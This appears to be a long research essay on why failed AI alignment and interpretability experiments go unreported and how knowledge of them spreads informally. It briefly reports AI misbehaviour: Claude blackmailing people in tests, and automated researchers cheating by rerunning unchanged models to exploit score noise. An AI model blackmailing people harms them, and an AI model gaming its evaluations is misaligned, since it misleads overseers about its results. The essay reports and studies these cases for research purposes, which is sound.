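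This is close to one of the ideas behind VINC-S. EleutherAI cites it as some evidence that paraphrase invariance won't be useful in general, though its own tests of paraphrase invariance found that it might help slightly. The group thinks the idea is worth retrying on future models, because a more capable model is more likely to treat paraphrases as equivalent. If that is right, anyone recording the failure should state that it applies only to the models of 2023.

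The failure of CCS did not rule out every method that works without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, described an algorithm that fine-tunes a model on labels the model produced itself. The algorithm was competitive with training on human labels on questions about common misconceptions, on checking answers to school mathematics problems and on judging how helpful a reply is. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the assistant did better than a similar one trained with human supervision.

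The team could tell that the method worked because these tests used tasks with human labels, but the method is meant for tasks that people cannot check. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three difficulties that such methods are likely to meet in realistic use. Roger, who had criticised CCS three years earlier, was a co-author. The paper also tests methods that train on easy labelled questions in the hope that the model will generalise to hard ones.

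No method reliably did well on all three challenges. The team tried two remedies: combining several predictors, and combining label-free training with training on easy questions. Both sometimes did better than the existing methods, but neither was reliable. Unlike the early doubts about CCS, this result appeared from the start as a full study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, with datasets that others can use to test their own methods.

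## Why failed attempts are not written up

A failed attempt can stay unpublished because reviewers rejected the paper or because nobody wrote one. In fields where people have counted, the second reason is much more common.

### Rejected or never submitted

*Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) collected 54 surveys of medical researchers about why some of their studies were unpublished. In the median survey, the researchers had never submitted 85% of the unpublished studies to a journal, and the figure was at least 55% in every survey. They cited journal rejection for a median of 6%. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority, at 33%, while fear of rejection and an unimportant or negative result each accounted for 12%.

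Those surveys covered all unpublished studies, including successful ones. The TESS survey experiments allow a count of null results alone, and the proportion is similar, with 31 of the 38 unpublished null results never written up. Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra* (2014), an article about one of the researchers behind that count, reports the reasons given in 26 detailed email replies. Fifteen people had dropped the project because they assumed nobody else would find it interesting, even if they did. Nine had moved on to other work.

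Medical journals accept positive and negative submissions at almost the same rate (pooled odds ratio 1.06 in favour of positive ones), but this doesn't rule out editorial bias, because researchers may hold back papers they expect to be rejected. *Misunderstanding publication bias* (Senn, Berger and Roger, 2012) shows that biased editors could produce the same figure. In its illustration, a journal favours positive studies, and researchers submit only if they have at least a 20% chance of acceptance. To reach that chance, a positive study needs a quality score of 46 out of 100 and a negative one needs 66. At these cut-offs both have the same chance of acceptance, and the bias shows up only in the higher quality of the negative papers. One study of journal submissions did find that negative papers were better on average and no less likely to be accepted.

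Expected rejection is also the most common worry in Springer Nature's survey. Of the 1,489 respondents who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried, 69% said journals were unlikely to accept them. In the same group, 52% did not know which journal to send them to, and 37% had not known that publishing null results was possible.

In *The role of results in deciding to publish*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023) asked authors, reviewers and editors how likely they were to submit, recommend or accept two hypothetical studies, one statistically significant and one not. Authors favored the significant study by 25 percentage points, reviewers by 14 and editors by 17. The samples were too small to rank the three groups with confidence, and only 10 to 14% of the people invited took part. About half of the respondents made practically no distinction between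 the two studies.

Reviewers may influence what goes into a paper more than whether it gets written. In *Extent, Awareness and Perception of Dissemination Bias in Qualitative Research*, about 32% of 279 researchers said comments from a reviewer or editor were one reason they had left out important findings.

Negative results therefore go unpublished more often because researchers don't write them up than because reviewers reject them, although researchers hold back partly because they expect rejection. That expectation should matter less in alignment research, where people can post their work without peer review.

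### The writer pays and other people benefit

*Authors are also reviewers*, a follow-up to the argument about editors, describes the decision to submit as a calculation. If P is the chance of acceptance, R the reward for publishing and C the cost of submitting, a rational author submits when

P × R − C > 0, or P > C/R

If a paper takes three weeks to write and its author would give six weeks' work to have it published, it is worth writing and submitting when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. Publication on an open forum is certain, so the author posts whenever the expected credit is worth more to them than the time spent writing. But posting on a forum doesn't increase that credit. If a post about a failure brings its author almost none, even two days of writing is too much. This calculation leaves out the time the post would save other people.

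Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams list the time it takes to write up negative results and the lack of citations among the causes of publication bias. In Springer Nature's survey, 35% of respondents who had never tried to share their null results expected fewer citations, and 32% saw no incentive. A negative result can also get few citations because it ends the research that would have cited it. According to one materials scientist in the survey, their paper showed that a line of research on coal depended on false positives. Many people read the paper, but work in the area practically stopped, so hardly anyone was left to cite it.

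Competition can further discourage researchers from sharing failures. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which both society and the competing researchers do better when failures are public, if competition is not too fierce. In a winner-takes-all race, such as one for a patent, a researcher who reveals a dead end helps rivals avoid it.

To test whether time and money are the main obstacle to writing up failures, a fellowship programme could pay a random half of its fellows to spend an extra week writing up whatever had failed. If they published no more failures than the other fellows, the main obstacle would be something else.

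### A convincing null result takes more work

Experimenters conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* points out that this makes null results harder to interpret than positive ones. A significant result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not (0.80/0.05), whereas a null result is only 4.75 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one (0.95/0.20). To make a null result equally strong evidence, the experimenter would have to cut the chance of missing a real effect to about 6%, which takes nearly 60% more participants in a simple comparison of two groups.

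In alignment research, the extra work is more likely to be tuning, a stronger baseline or a positive control. A researcher who has just seen a method fail has little reason to spend another two weeks on it. This probably explains why some failures never become publishable, but it can't explain the unwritten null results that Franco and colleagues counted, because those studies already had adequate samples.

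If this explanation is right, researchers will write up failures much more often when the controls are already finished. A programme with records of its projects could check this by comparing how often failures with and without a properly tuned baseline were written up.

### Reviewers' shortcuts

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, gives reviewers a list of 14 poor reasons for criticising a paper. The list includes "The results are negative" and the complaint that results do not surpass the state of the art. Rogers and Augenstein, who drew up the list, argued in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020) that overloaded reviewers use such shortcuts because careful comparison is slow, unpaid work.

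*LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 conference report in which these reviewing shortcuts made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews. The report gives no separate figure for complaints about negative results. In the 500 review excerpts that Purkayastha's team labelled, the most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason. Such a request is hard to satisfy when the result is negative, because there is always another setting in which the method might have worked.

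The cleanest test of whether reviewers are biased against negative results is to send them two versions of the same paper that differ only in the result. *Authors are also reviewers* refers to considerable evidence from such experiments that reviewers reject the negative version more often. In alignment, however, negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were scarce before 2025 even on forums without reviewers, which suggests that reviewers are not the main obstacle.

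### Looking incompetent

Researchers may also worry that readers will blame them for a failed attempt, especially if the method is well established. Gencoglu and colleagues suggest that even researchers with a positive result leave out their failures because they think these would devalue the work.

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a related fear about conferences that publish the reviews of rejected papers. More than half of the researchers who avoided these conferences said that later reviewers would judge a paper more harshly if they knew it had been rejected. The next most common reason was that critical comments stay on the public record even if they are wrong or the authors have since changed the paper. Some also mentioned embarrassment. These answers concern rejected papers in general, but a paper reporting a negative result is at least as likely to be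 rejected.

In its survey, Springer Nature also questioned 1,228 authors whose most recent null-result paper had been accepted by a journal, so such fears can be compared with their experience.

| Concern | Feared by those who had never tried to share | Reported by authors of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer citations | 35% | 5% |
| A poor opinion among peers | 21% | 8% |
| Embarrassment or feeling like a failure | 16% | 7% |
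| Harm to career | 13% | 6% |

Among researchers whose papers were accepted, 72% named at least one positive outcome, 20% named at least one negative outcome or concern, and some named both. The most common benefit was inspiring a new hypothesis or method (39%), and 28% said the paper had prevented unnecessary duplication. Twenty per cent reported a career benefit, over three times as many as reported career harm.

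This suggests that the fears are exaggerated, but the two groups differ. People who expected trouble may have had good reason to keep quiet, and the second column excludes everyone whose paper was rejected. Of the 777 respondents whose latest null-result paper was rejected, 93% thought the null results contributed. Researchers can also suffer serious harm after publication. One physicist reported losing a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, although other researchers now cite the paper often.

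Letting researchers post anonymously would help measure how much embarrassment keeps them from writing up failures. If researchers with failures chose anonymity much more often than those with successes, and junior researchers chose it more often than senior ones, concern about reputation would be a likely reason.

### Running out of time

Alignment fellowships last a few months, and a fellow whose project fails near the end may start a new job before writing anything. No figure exists for how often this happens, and the nearest evidence is again from medicine, where Song and colleagues found that problems with authors accounted for a median of 10% of unpublished studies. This category includes job changes, but also disputes with co-authors and cases where each person expected someone else to write the paper.

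Fellows also run out of time on successful projects, so short fellowships can explain a bias against failures only if fellows write up their successes first. Comparing failures from the first month with failures from the last could test whether time is the obstacle. If it is, fellows should have written up more of the early failures, although they may have spent the remaining time on a replacement project.

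A method or model can also become obsolete before the paper appears. This explanation has the weakest evidence, because neither Song's categories nor Springer Nature's list of concerns includes it. It is plausible for results like DeepMind's on ghost grads, which concern one detail of SAE training, but less so for the proofs about contrast-consistent search (CCS), which hold for any model. If obsolescence matters, we would expect researchers to write up fewer failures on models that people have stopped using than on models still in use.

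### What AI companies hold back

Researchers at AI companies may also need permission to publish. The evidence on how this works is mostly testimony, much of it anonymous. *On closed-door AI safety research*, by a participant in the MATS training programme, collects accounts from three companies and says it is speculative in places.

Accounts of publishing safety research at OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published, but added that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. An unnamed former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Negative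 results often present a problem without a solution, so they may be harder to publish too, but this is one person's account of policy work.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. DeepMind's interpretability team still published its negative results on SAEs that year. Two unnamed Anthropic researchers described a fairly free system in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. One added that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything.

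None of these accounts compares failed methods with successful ones. The writer who collected them thinks that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work. A company could check whether its internal review delays or blocks negative results more often than positive ones. Outside AI, bans on sharing null results seem fairly rare. In Springer Nature's survey, 9% of the respondents who had never tried to share theirs said their institution or funder did not permit it.

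Public relations probably matter most when the failure involves a company's own product. One reader of the MATS participant's post complained that newspapers had vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had blackmailed people in tests, though another blamed how Anthropic had presented the behaviour. A report that a commercial model's safeguard does not work could bring similar coverage, whereas a failed probe on a small open model is unlikely to interest newspapers.

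### Whether failures can be dangerous to publish

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so publishing it could help a rival company or a hostile government. Even a report of a failed method can save them time by ruling out an approach. Suppose one of ten candidate methods works and each takes a month to test. A team that tries them in random order will need 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. If someone publishes six of the methods that fail, the average falls to 2.5 months.

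Those three months could be a benefit or a danger, depending on the method. If the method is a better way to detect deception, most people who care about safety would want every company to find it sooner. If it is a training method that would mainly make models more powerful, a company has a commercial reason to keep the dead ends secret, and people worried about dangerous systems may also want them kept secret.

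Reporting failed safeguards poses a more direct risk. If a company reports that a filter it still uses misses a certain kind of request, attackers learn what to try. Delaney and colleagues see relatively little problem with publishing interpretability research, but think some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. By that standard, researchers have little reason to withhold results on most of the failed probes, SAEs and steering vectors they have tested on open models. A company that finds a hole in a safeguard could reasonably wait to publish until it has fixed the hole.

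### When silence is reasonable

Lee wants researchers to publish more failures, but still describes leaving them unpublished as a sensible response to scarce attention. Sharing mainly what worked made sense when finding a relevant failure took longer than trying the idea again. Lee also warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

Writing up a small failed experiment can take more time than it saves. Suppose a probe fails after four hours' work. A careful post about it takes eight hours to write, and 200 people spend three minutes each reading it, which adds ten more. To save more than those 18 hours, the post has to spare at least five people the same experiment, and most posts about failures of this size probably would not.

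*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) goes further, arguing that null results are only an absence of evidence and citing the statistician Ronald Fisher's advice that researchers may safely ignore them. It accepts that reporting them can make estimates of an effect more precise and stop others from running equally uninformative tests. The argument is roughly right for a hurried test that would probably have failed even if the effect existed, but wrong for an experiment with a good chance of detecting the effect. By the calculation above, even a conventional null result from such an experiment is 4.75 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one.

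The argument for not publishing is also much weaker when the failed project took a long time. If a project took 500 hours, and writing and reading the write-up take 50 in total, publishing is worthwhile when it has more than a 10% chance of preventing one full repeat. That chance is highest for ideas that many people will think of independently, such as repairing CCS, which researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried in 2023.

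When a failed attempt contradicts a result that people already believe, leaving it unpublished can do far more harm than making someone spend hours repeating the test. The two TESS researchers who later published support for their hypotheses, for example, left readers without the strongest evidence against those hypotheses. The equivalent in alignment would be a team that knows a monitoring method fails on new data and says nothing while others rely on it.

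Lee argues that language models have largely solved the problem of readers' limited attention, because they can search thousands of failure reports and show a researcher only the relevant ones. Lee has not tested this, and a model's summary of badly run experiments may be no more reliable than the experiments. But if researchers read reports only when they need them, most of the remaining effort is in the writing. Spending eight hours writing up a four-hour failure would still be worthwhile only if it spared at least two people the same work, whereas a ten-minute note would need only about a 4% chance of sparing one.

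## How knowledge of failures passes by word of mouth

Telling a colleague about a failure is quicker than writing even a ten-minute note. A researcher gives up on a method and tells colleagues over lunch or in a team chat. Months later, a newcomer proposes the same method to one of them, who advises against it. The colleague may remember only that it didn't work, leaving the newcomer unable to find out which model the researcher used or how long they tried. Most of these conversations leave no record, so the evidence comes from the few that people later mentioned in public.

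### The work behind a one-word warning

In the best-documented case, Neel Nanda warned BorisTheBrave that the way language models memorise facts was a "cursed" topic. *Fact Finding* (2023) describes Nanda's own earlier attempt, with Rajamanoharan and colleagues, to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Using 1,500 athletes, they traced the lookup to five layers containing about 50,000 neurons, the model's basic computing units. A linear probe could read the sport from the activations after those layers, but the team could not explain how the neurons had produced it and gave up after six or seven person-months.

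In the fourth of five posts on the project, Google DeepMind's team argued that they should have expected this. A network that generalises relies on features that many examples share, such as edges in images, and researchers can look for those features in its intermediate steps. Pure memorisation offers no useful shared features, since knowing which team LeBron James plays for says almost nothing about Donovan Mitchell's. One can still describe a neuron by how strongly it responds to each athlete, for instance

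3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

and the network's output is a sum of such lists. The description is exact, but it is only a lookup table, which is what the team had hoped to explain.

BorisTheBrave published *My failed AI safety research projects Q1 Q2 2025* about 18 months after this argument became public, and he gave much the same explanation. The DeepMind team had also trained small networks much like his, to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels. They mentioned in one sentence that these networks were no easier to interpret and said the details were in the fourth post, but readers could not find them there. A reader, LawrenceC, asked about this, and on 5 January 2024 he added to his comment that the team had told him privately that the experiments were missing because the results were "uniformly negative".

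It is unclear whether BorisTheBrave knew about those experiments, and a full account of them might not have stopped him, because he was working mainly to learn. But to find out about them, anyone planning such a network in 2025 would have had to notice one sentence in a long post and an edit to a comment below it.

Someone who hears only that the topic is cursed also misses how limited the team's conclusion was, since they had studied only one model and one kind of fact. They recommended studying how models represent facts and use them later, which they thought more promising than studying how models look them up. They also wrote that they were nowhere near ruling out an explanation of the lookup and would still be very excited to see progress. Only one word of Nanda's warning to BorisTheBrave is on record, so he may have told him all of this.

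In a later review of the project, Nanda wrote that his pessimism was also based on other evidence. He found it hard to say whether the project had influenced anyone beyond the people he mentors or manages. He had a similar difficulty with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and told Marks it was awkward to convey his overall change of mind alongside an experiment that was only one reason for it. People who repeat a senior researcher's conclusion are likely to attribute it to whichever experiment they remember, even if that experiment could not support it alone.

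### Document comments, chats and social media

In the same exchange, Marks said he was disappointed by the applications that interpretability researchers had chosen to test, and that he should probably write publicly about better ones "instead of leaving my thoughts in cranky google doc comments and slack messages". The remark shows that a prominent researcher's reasons for doubting other people's projects were mostly in comments and messages that few people could read. It is not evidence of hidden failed experiments, because he was talking about promising applications. Nanda, whose team had just given SAEs a lower priority partly because of such tests, replied that he was "very in the market for suggestions", so apparently even he had not heard all of Marks's ideas.

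Marks then gave some of his reasons. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought more of it lay in overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks the user believes. The exchange took place on X, and Marks copied it to LessWrong, where people looking into SAEs are more likely to find it.

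Lan and colleagues describe the same problem across mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Critiques, replications and small negative results about published papers are scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private correspondence. They mostly reach people who follow or write to the right researchers, and some will disappear if someone deletes a thread or server. This material may also be missing from language models' training data, so the models may be less able than Lee hopes to find relevant failures for whoever needs them.

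One example concerns a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies who receives an object in a sentence. In a comment on a forum post, a researcher reported retesting the circuit with another method and recovering only a fraction of the original effect, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the original paper would not know of any doubt about the result.

Lan and colleagues also cite an online discussion of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap and three co-authors. Marks wrote there, "In fact, this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" He was probably referring to the paper's central experiment, training SAEs on random networks. The earlier versions may have appeared in overlooked papers, so his remark does not show that anyone had kept a result private.

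### Repeating a dead end and avoiding a good method

A researcher who never hears about a failure may repeat it, and one who hears only a vague rumour may avoid a method that would have worked. The first researcher at least finds out that the method fails. In the second case, nobody runs the test that would correct the rumour.

Rumours also make it easy to count one failure several times. In the earlier example, one failure by an average team lowered the chance that a method works from 30% to 18%. A newcomer who hears about that failure from three people, and assumes they mean three different attempts, will arrive at 6% instead. If the method is worth a month's work whenever its chance of working is above 10%, the newcomer and everyone else who counts the rumour three times will wrongly drop it.

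People may even avoid an idea because they imagine that someone has tried it. One forum writer complained that in some research areas, nobody outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on alignment, really knew what it had tried, what had failed or why. The writer thought MIRI's secrecy was understandable. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had linked to some papers he considered failures, but the writer knew of no detailed account of what went wrong. Outsiders were left to repeat MIRI's mistakes or trust its judgement.

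The writer also suspected that people were afraid to suggest unusual ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tried them in secret. For example, the writer made up a deliberately silly way to divide a team's work and asked how anyone could know that MIRI had not tried that too. This is one outsider's impression. A reader replied that other groups' approaches were more varied than the writer had claimed and that funding for beginners was easier to get. The writer partly agreed, but neither returned to the complaint about MIRI.

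### How researchers wrote off neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons can work about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for finding circuits. Many interpretability researchers have believed that single neurons are poorly suited to explaining what a language model does, because concepts seem to be spread across many of them, and this belief helped motivate SAEs.

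The purpose is circuit tracing, which looks for a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. The team's test was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked components by their estimated effect on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. They kept the top-ranked ones as the circuit C, and set every other component to its average activation. If m is the remaining gap between the scores, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average, then

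faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. The team also removed the circuit to check that the behaviour disappeared.

Earlier comparisons had used a layer's outputs, which mix its neurons' values together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. The usual method of estimating each component's effect is noisy in deep models, so they replaced it with RelP, a newer method that needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, which closed the gap with SAEs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

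Anyone who heard only that neurons don't work would not have learned which activations the researchers had used or how they had ranked them, and both affected the result. Researchers had also published arguments and experiments supporting the belief about neurons, so it did not spread only by word of mouth. A method that people abandoned purely because of a rumour would be much harder to document, since the rumour may never have been written down.

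The new result is also limited because a small circuit is not necessarily one that people can understand, and because the main benchmark uses simple sentences built from templates. In a separate case study, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that encode steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. This does not rebut Nanda's warning about facts, because it shows which neurons carry a fact, whereas Nanda's team wanted to know how the network's parameters look the fact up.

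### Who does not hear about failures

Word of mouth favours people who already know each other. Transformer describes a field concentrated in the Bay Area and London, where researchers often share offices, homes and friends. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. One is "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

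Training programmes let some newcomers in, but applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A place at MATS helped BorisTheBrave, who had struggled to find collaborators and whose own online community was mostly interested in making games. *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* describes how, at MATS, he was surrounded by people focused on AI safety and got many ideas to try from them. His main project there, with the non-profit Redwood Research, was not ready to write about, partly because Redwood has high standards for publication. His colleagues could presumably hear how it was going long before anyone outside did.

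Drafts can also pass from friend to friend. The reader who told BorisTheBrave that most failed projects are never written up had worked with ITDA too. That reader got the draft paper from a former collaborator, who got it from the method's developer.

Newcomers can miss published work as well. In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham (2025) tested SAEs with extra layers and asked for a mentor because he was new to the field. A commenter pointed him to a paper he had not known about, which had a similar design and similar results. Researchers in natural language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods.

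None of this evidence shows how often outsiders repeat failures that insiders know about. Someone could measure it by asking researchers inside and outside the main hubs which of ten failed methods they had heard of. Asking what model and baseline each failure involved would also show how much detail the insiders had lost.

### What word of mouth does well

Speed matters in AI safety, and talking to people is faster than publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Within two weeks of DeepMind's post, LawrenceC had learned why the toy experiments were missing from it. People are also more candid in private, as the DeepMind team was with LawrenceC about results it had left out.

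A colleague who has worked with the team may also know how reliable they are, and so how much weight the failure deserves. A stranger reading a short post can't easily judge this.

Outsiders can get some of these benefits by posting unfinished work. Abraham's biggest technical problem was dead features, which were more common in his deeper SAEs. A commenter recommended two optimisers that had fixed the problem in other SAEs and made training faster. The commenter then tried stacking several sparse layers and shared the results, which convinced Abraham to try one of the optimisers. Abraham replied with a remedy he had recently found himself.

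Nanda's warning also seems to have been sound, since BorisTheBrave found no readable structure either. A mentor giving such a warning could take a few more seconds to add that the team spent about six months on one small model and one kind of fact. A newcomer with a different model or a new tool could then judge whether the warning still applies.

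## What repeated failures cost

The usual argument for publishing a failure is that it saves other people from repeating it. That benefit depends on someone else planning the same work, finding the report, believing it, and then using the time for something better.

Many failures are too particular for anyone to repeat. Few people would have thought of the changes BorisTheBrave made to ITDA, for example. But researchers who have read the same papers sometimes arrive at the same idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected methods for making a small model less deceptive, some from experienced safety researchers and some from automated researchers, which are AI systems that propose, run and evaluate experiments with little human help. The best human method and the best automated one were both based on training the model to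 answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, and both cited the same earlier paper on the technique.

Even a relevant report may not reach the people who need it. *The benefits of sharing null results* quotes an American medical researcher who, years later, saw the faults of a widely used method mentioned only briefly in two articles. Learning of these faults sooner would have saved more than two years of research.

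Readers who find a report may not act on it. In the same survey, 27% of researchers had at some point changed a planned study to avoid duplicating a null result, and 13% had cancelled one. These figures suggest that researchers adjust projects more often than they drop them, which is sensible if the earlier study may have been done poorly. They don't show how often a single report changes anyone's plans, because respondents could choose both answers and the question covered their whole careers.

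A team that drops an idea also needs a better one to try. After one failure by an average team, the steering method in the earlier example has an 18% chance of working, so another average team has about a 9% chance of success (0.18 × 0.48). Switching to a new idea as promising as this one was at the start would raise that to about 14%. A report of the first failure is much less useful if the team's other ideas are worse, or if the researcher is a beginner who would learn a lot from repeating the experiment.

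Lee cites an estimate that 85% of research investment is avoidable waste, but the figure is little help in estimating what repeated failures cost. That waste has other causes besides failing to take account of earlier evidence, and unpublished failures are only part of the missing evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose that after the first failure, five more teams each plan to spend three researcher-months on the steering method. The first team spends one researcher-month writing up its failure, and the report deters two of the five. That saves six researcher-months, or five after subtracting the time spent on the report.

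However, one of the deterred teams might have succeeded. If the method works, five independent teams all fail with probability 0.52⁵ = 0.0380, and three all fail with probability 0.52³ = 0.1406. Since there is only an 18.2% chance that the method works, the report raises the chance of missing a working method by

0.182 × (0.1406 − 0.0380) ≈ 0.0187

or about 1.9 percentage points. Dividing the five months saved by 0.0187 gives about 270. If people would willingly spend more than 270 researcher-months to have the method, publishing the failure loses more on average than it saves.

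| Teams deterred | Net months saved | Added chance of missing a working method | Value above which publishing loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 points | 310 months |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 points | 270 months |
| 3 | 8 | 4.2 points | 190 months |
| 5 | 14 | 17.5 points | 80 months |

The threshold falls as the report deters more teams, because fewer teams remain to discover that the reported failure was a mistake. A rumour may deter every team, and then nobody will find the mistake.

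A reliable way to detect deception would be worth 270 researcher-months, or more than 22 years of one person's work, but a slightly better probe would not. However, the calculation counts only the time the deterred teams save, not what they could achieve with it. If each of the two teams instead tries a separate new idea, as promising as this one was originally and as valuable if it works, each has a 14% chance of success. That easily makes up for the 1.9 percentage points lost, and publishing is then better for any method worth more than about four researcher-months. The case against publishing is therefore strong only if the method would be very valuable and the teams have nothing comparable to try instead.

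The trade-off improves further if the report states its scope. Suppose two of the five teams planned to reuse the first team's code and settings, which gave them only a 10% chance of success even if the method works. A vague report could deter any of the teams, but if a precise one deters only these two, it still saves five months. The added chance of missing a working method falls to about 0.5 percentage points, and the threshold rises to about 1,000 months.

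A precise report can also help the remaining teams avoid whatever may have gone wrong. If the method works and the report raises each team's chance of success with it from 48% to 66%, three teams that have read the report are about as likely to produce at least one success as five that have not.

### Rivals who hide dead ends

In this example, the first team loses only the month it spends writing. Competing companies can lose more by sharing a failure. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, analyse a model in which two firms choose between a safer line of research and a risky one that may be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end can move to the safer line while its rival keeps working on the risky one. If it shared the discovery, the rival would switch too and compete with it. Akcigit and Liu included the safer line to give firms this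 reason for secrecy, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*.

Suppose success on the safer line of research is worth 12 months of work, and only the first firm to succeed benefits. A firm working on that line alone gains all 12 months. If it tells an equally fast rival about the dead end and the rival switches to the safer line, each has an even chance of succeeding first, so the firm's expected gain falls to six months.

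Akcigit and Liu find that firms left to themselves waste effort by repeating each other's dead ends and by abandoning risky research too early. One way to understand the second problem is that a firm that hears nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival is still working or has given up. Secrecy can therefore make firms drop a good project as well as persist with a bad one. The paper also considers a centralized scheme that rewards firms for promptly disclosing what they are doing and what they have learned.

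More openness does not always help. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2022), in *Negative results in science*, model two players who each want to be first to invest in a risky project. When bad news stays private, each player thinks the other may have received some and dropped out, so they wait for more evidence before investing. A planner who mainly wants to avoid bad investments may therefore prefer secrecy. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti would address winner-takes-all competition before regulating transparency. A later version, *Information disclosure in preemption races*, finds that policies that promote disclosure equally for all firms may backfire when some firms disclose more than others, especially under severe competition.

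These models are theoretical, and they fit commercial AI research better than most alignment research. Alignment researchers usually gain little when another team wastes time, though they may still compete for jobs and credit.

### When a repeat is a replication

Repeating a failed attempt can be worth the effort. Two more independent failures would lower the chance that the steering method works from 18% to 6%, which is useful to know if many people are deciding whether to work on it. But somebody has to see all the results to make that update. If all six teams in the example fail and none publishes, nobody learns anything from the five replications, and each team still gives the method an 18% chance of working. Their combined results would put it below 1%.

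A repeat is more informative when the second team knows about the first attempt, because the team can then change whatever might have caused the failure, for instance by using another model or writing its own code.

Some repeats are misleading. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases in which their automated researchers tried to cheat, and in 26 of these the agent reran an unchanged model so that noise might raise its score.

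Separate failures can also become convincing when they are reported together. A Canadian biologist who responded to Springer Nature's survey said their group had discussed null results informally with a journal, which put them in touch with other groups whose papers on similar findings had been rejected. The groups submitted three papers together, and this work is now the mainstream of research in that area.

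### Cheap searches and cheap experiments

Lee argues that researchers should publish more failures, partly because language models can find them quickly. Searching before an experiment is worthwhile if the search takes less time than the experiment's length multiplied by the chance of finding a report that makes it unnecessary. For a four-hour experiment, a one-hour search needs more than a 25% chance of finding such a report. If a model can do the search in a minute, the chance only needs to be above about 0.4%.

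Language models are also making some experiments cheaper, which this comparison leaves out. Each automated researcher in Anthropic's study cost about $4 an hour to run, and five worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, for a total of at most $960 per problem. Chen and colleagues count 163 methods for deception, so each cost no more than about $6, plus roughly half an hour of training on one GPU. Human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. If one of them spent an hour writing up a failed method, that would cost as much as running the agents on 25 more methods, not counting the GPUs. Nobody will record failures from experiments this cheap unless the system does it automatically.

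Repeating failures costs far more on large models. In a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, twelve agents with eight GPUs each found their best method 80 hours before the end. In the remaining time, they had about 7,700 GPU-hours available and submitted 112 more models, none of them better. Avoiding even a few such attempts would pay for a lot of searching.

Searching can't turn up failures that nobody recorded. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that a literature with too few negative results will mislead AI systems that do science. Chauhan defines the "null result gap", Δ, as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. When one project repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated. If the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan's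 rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

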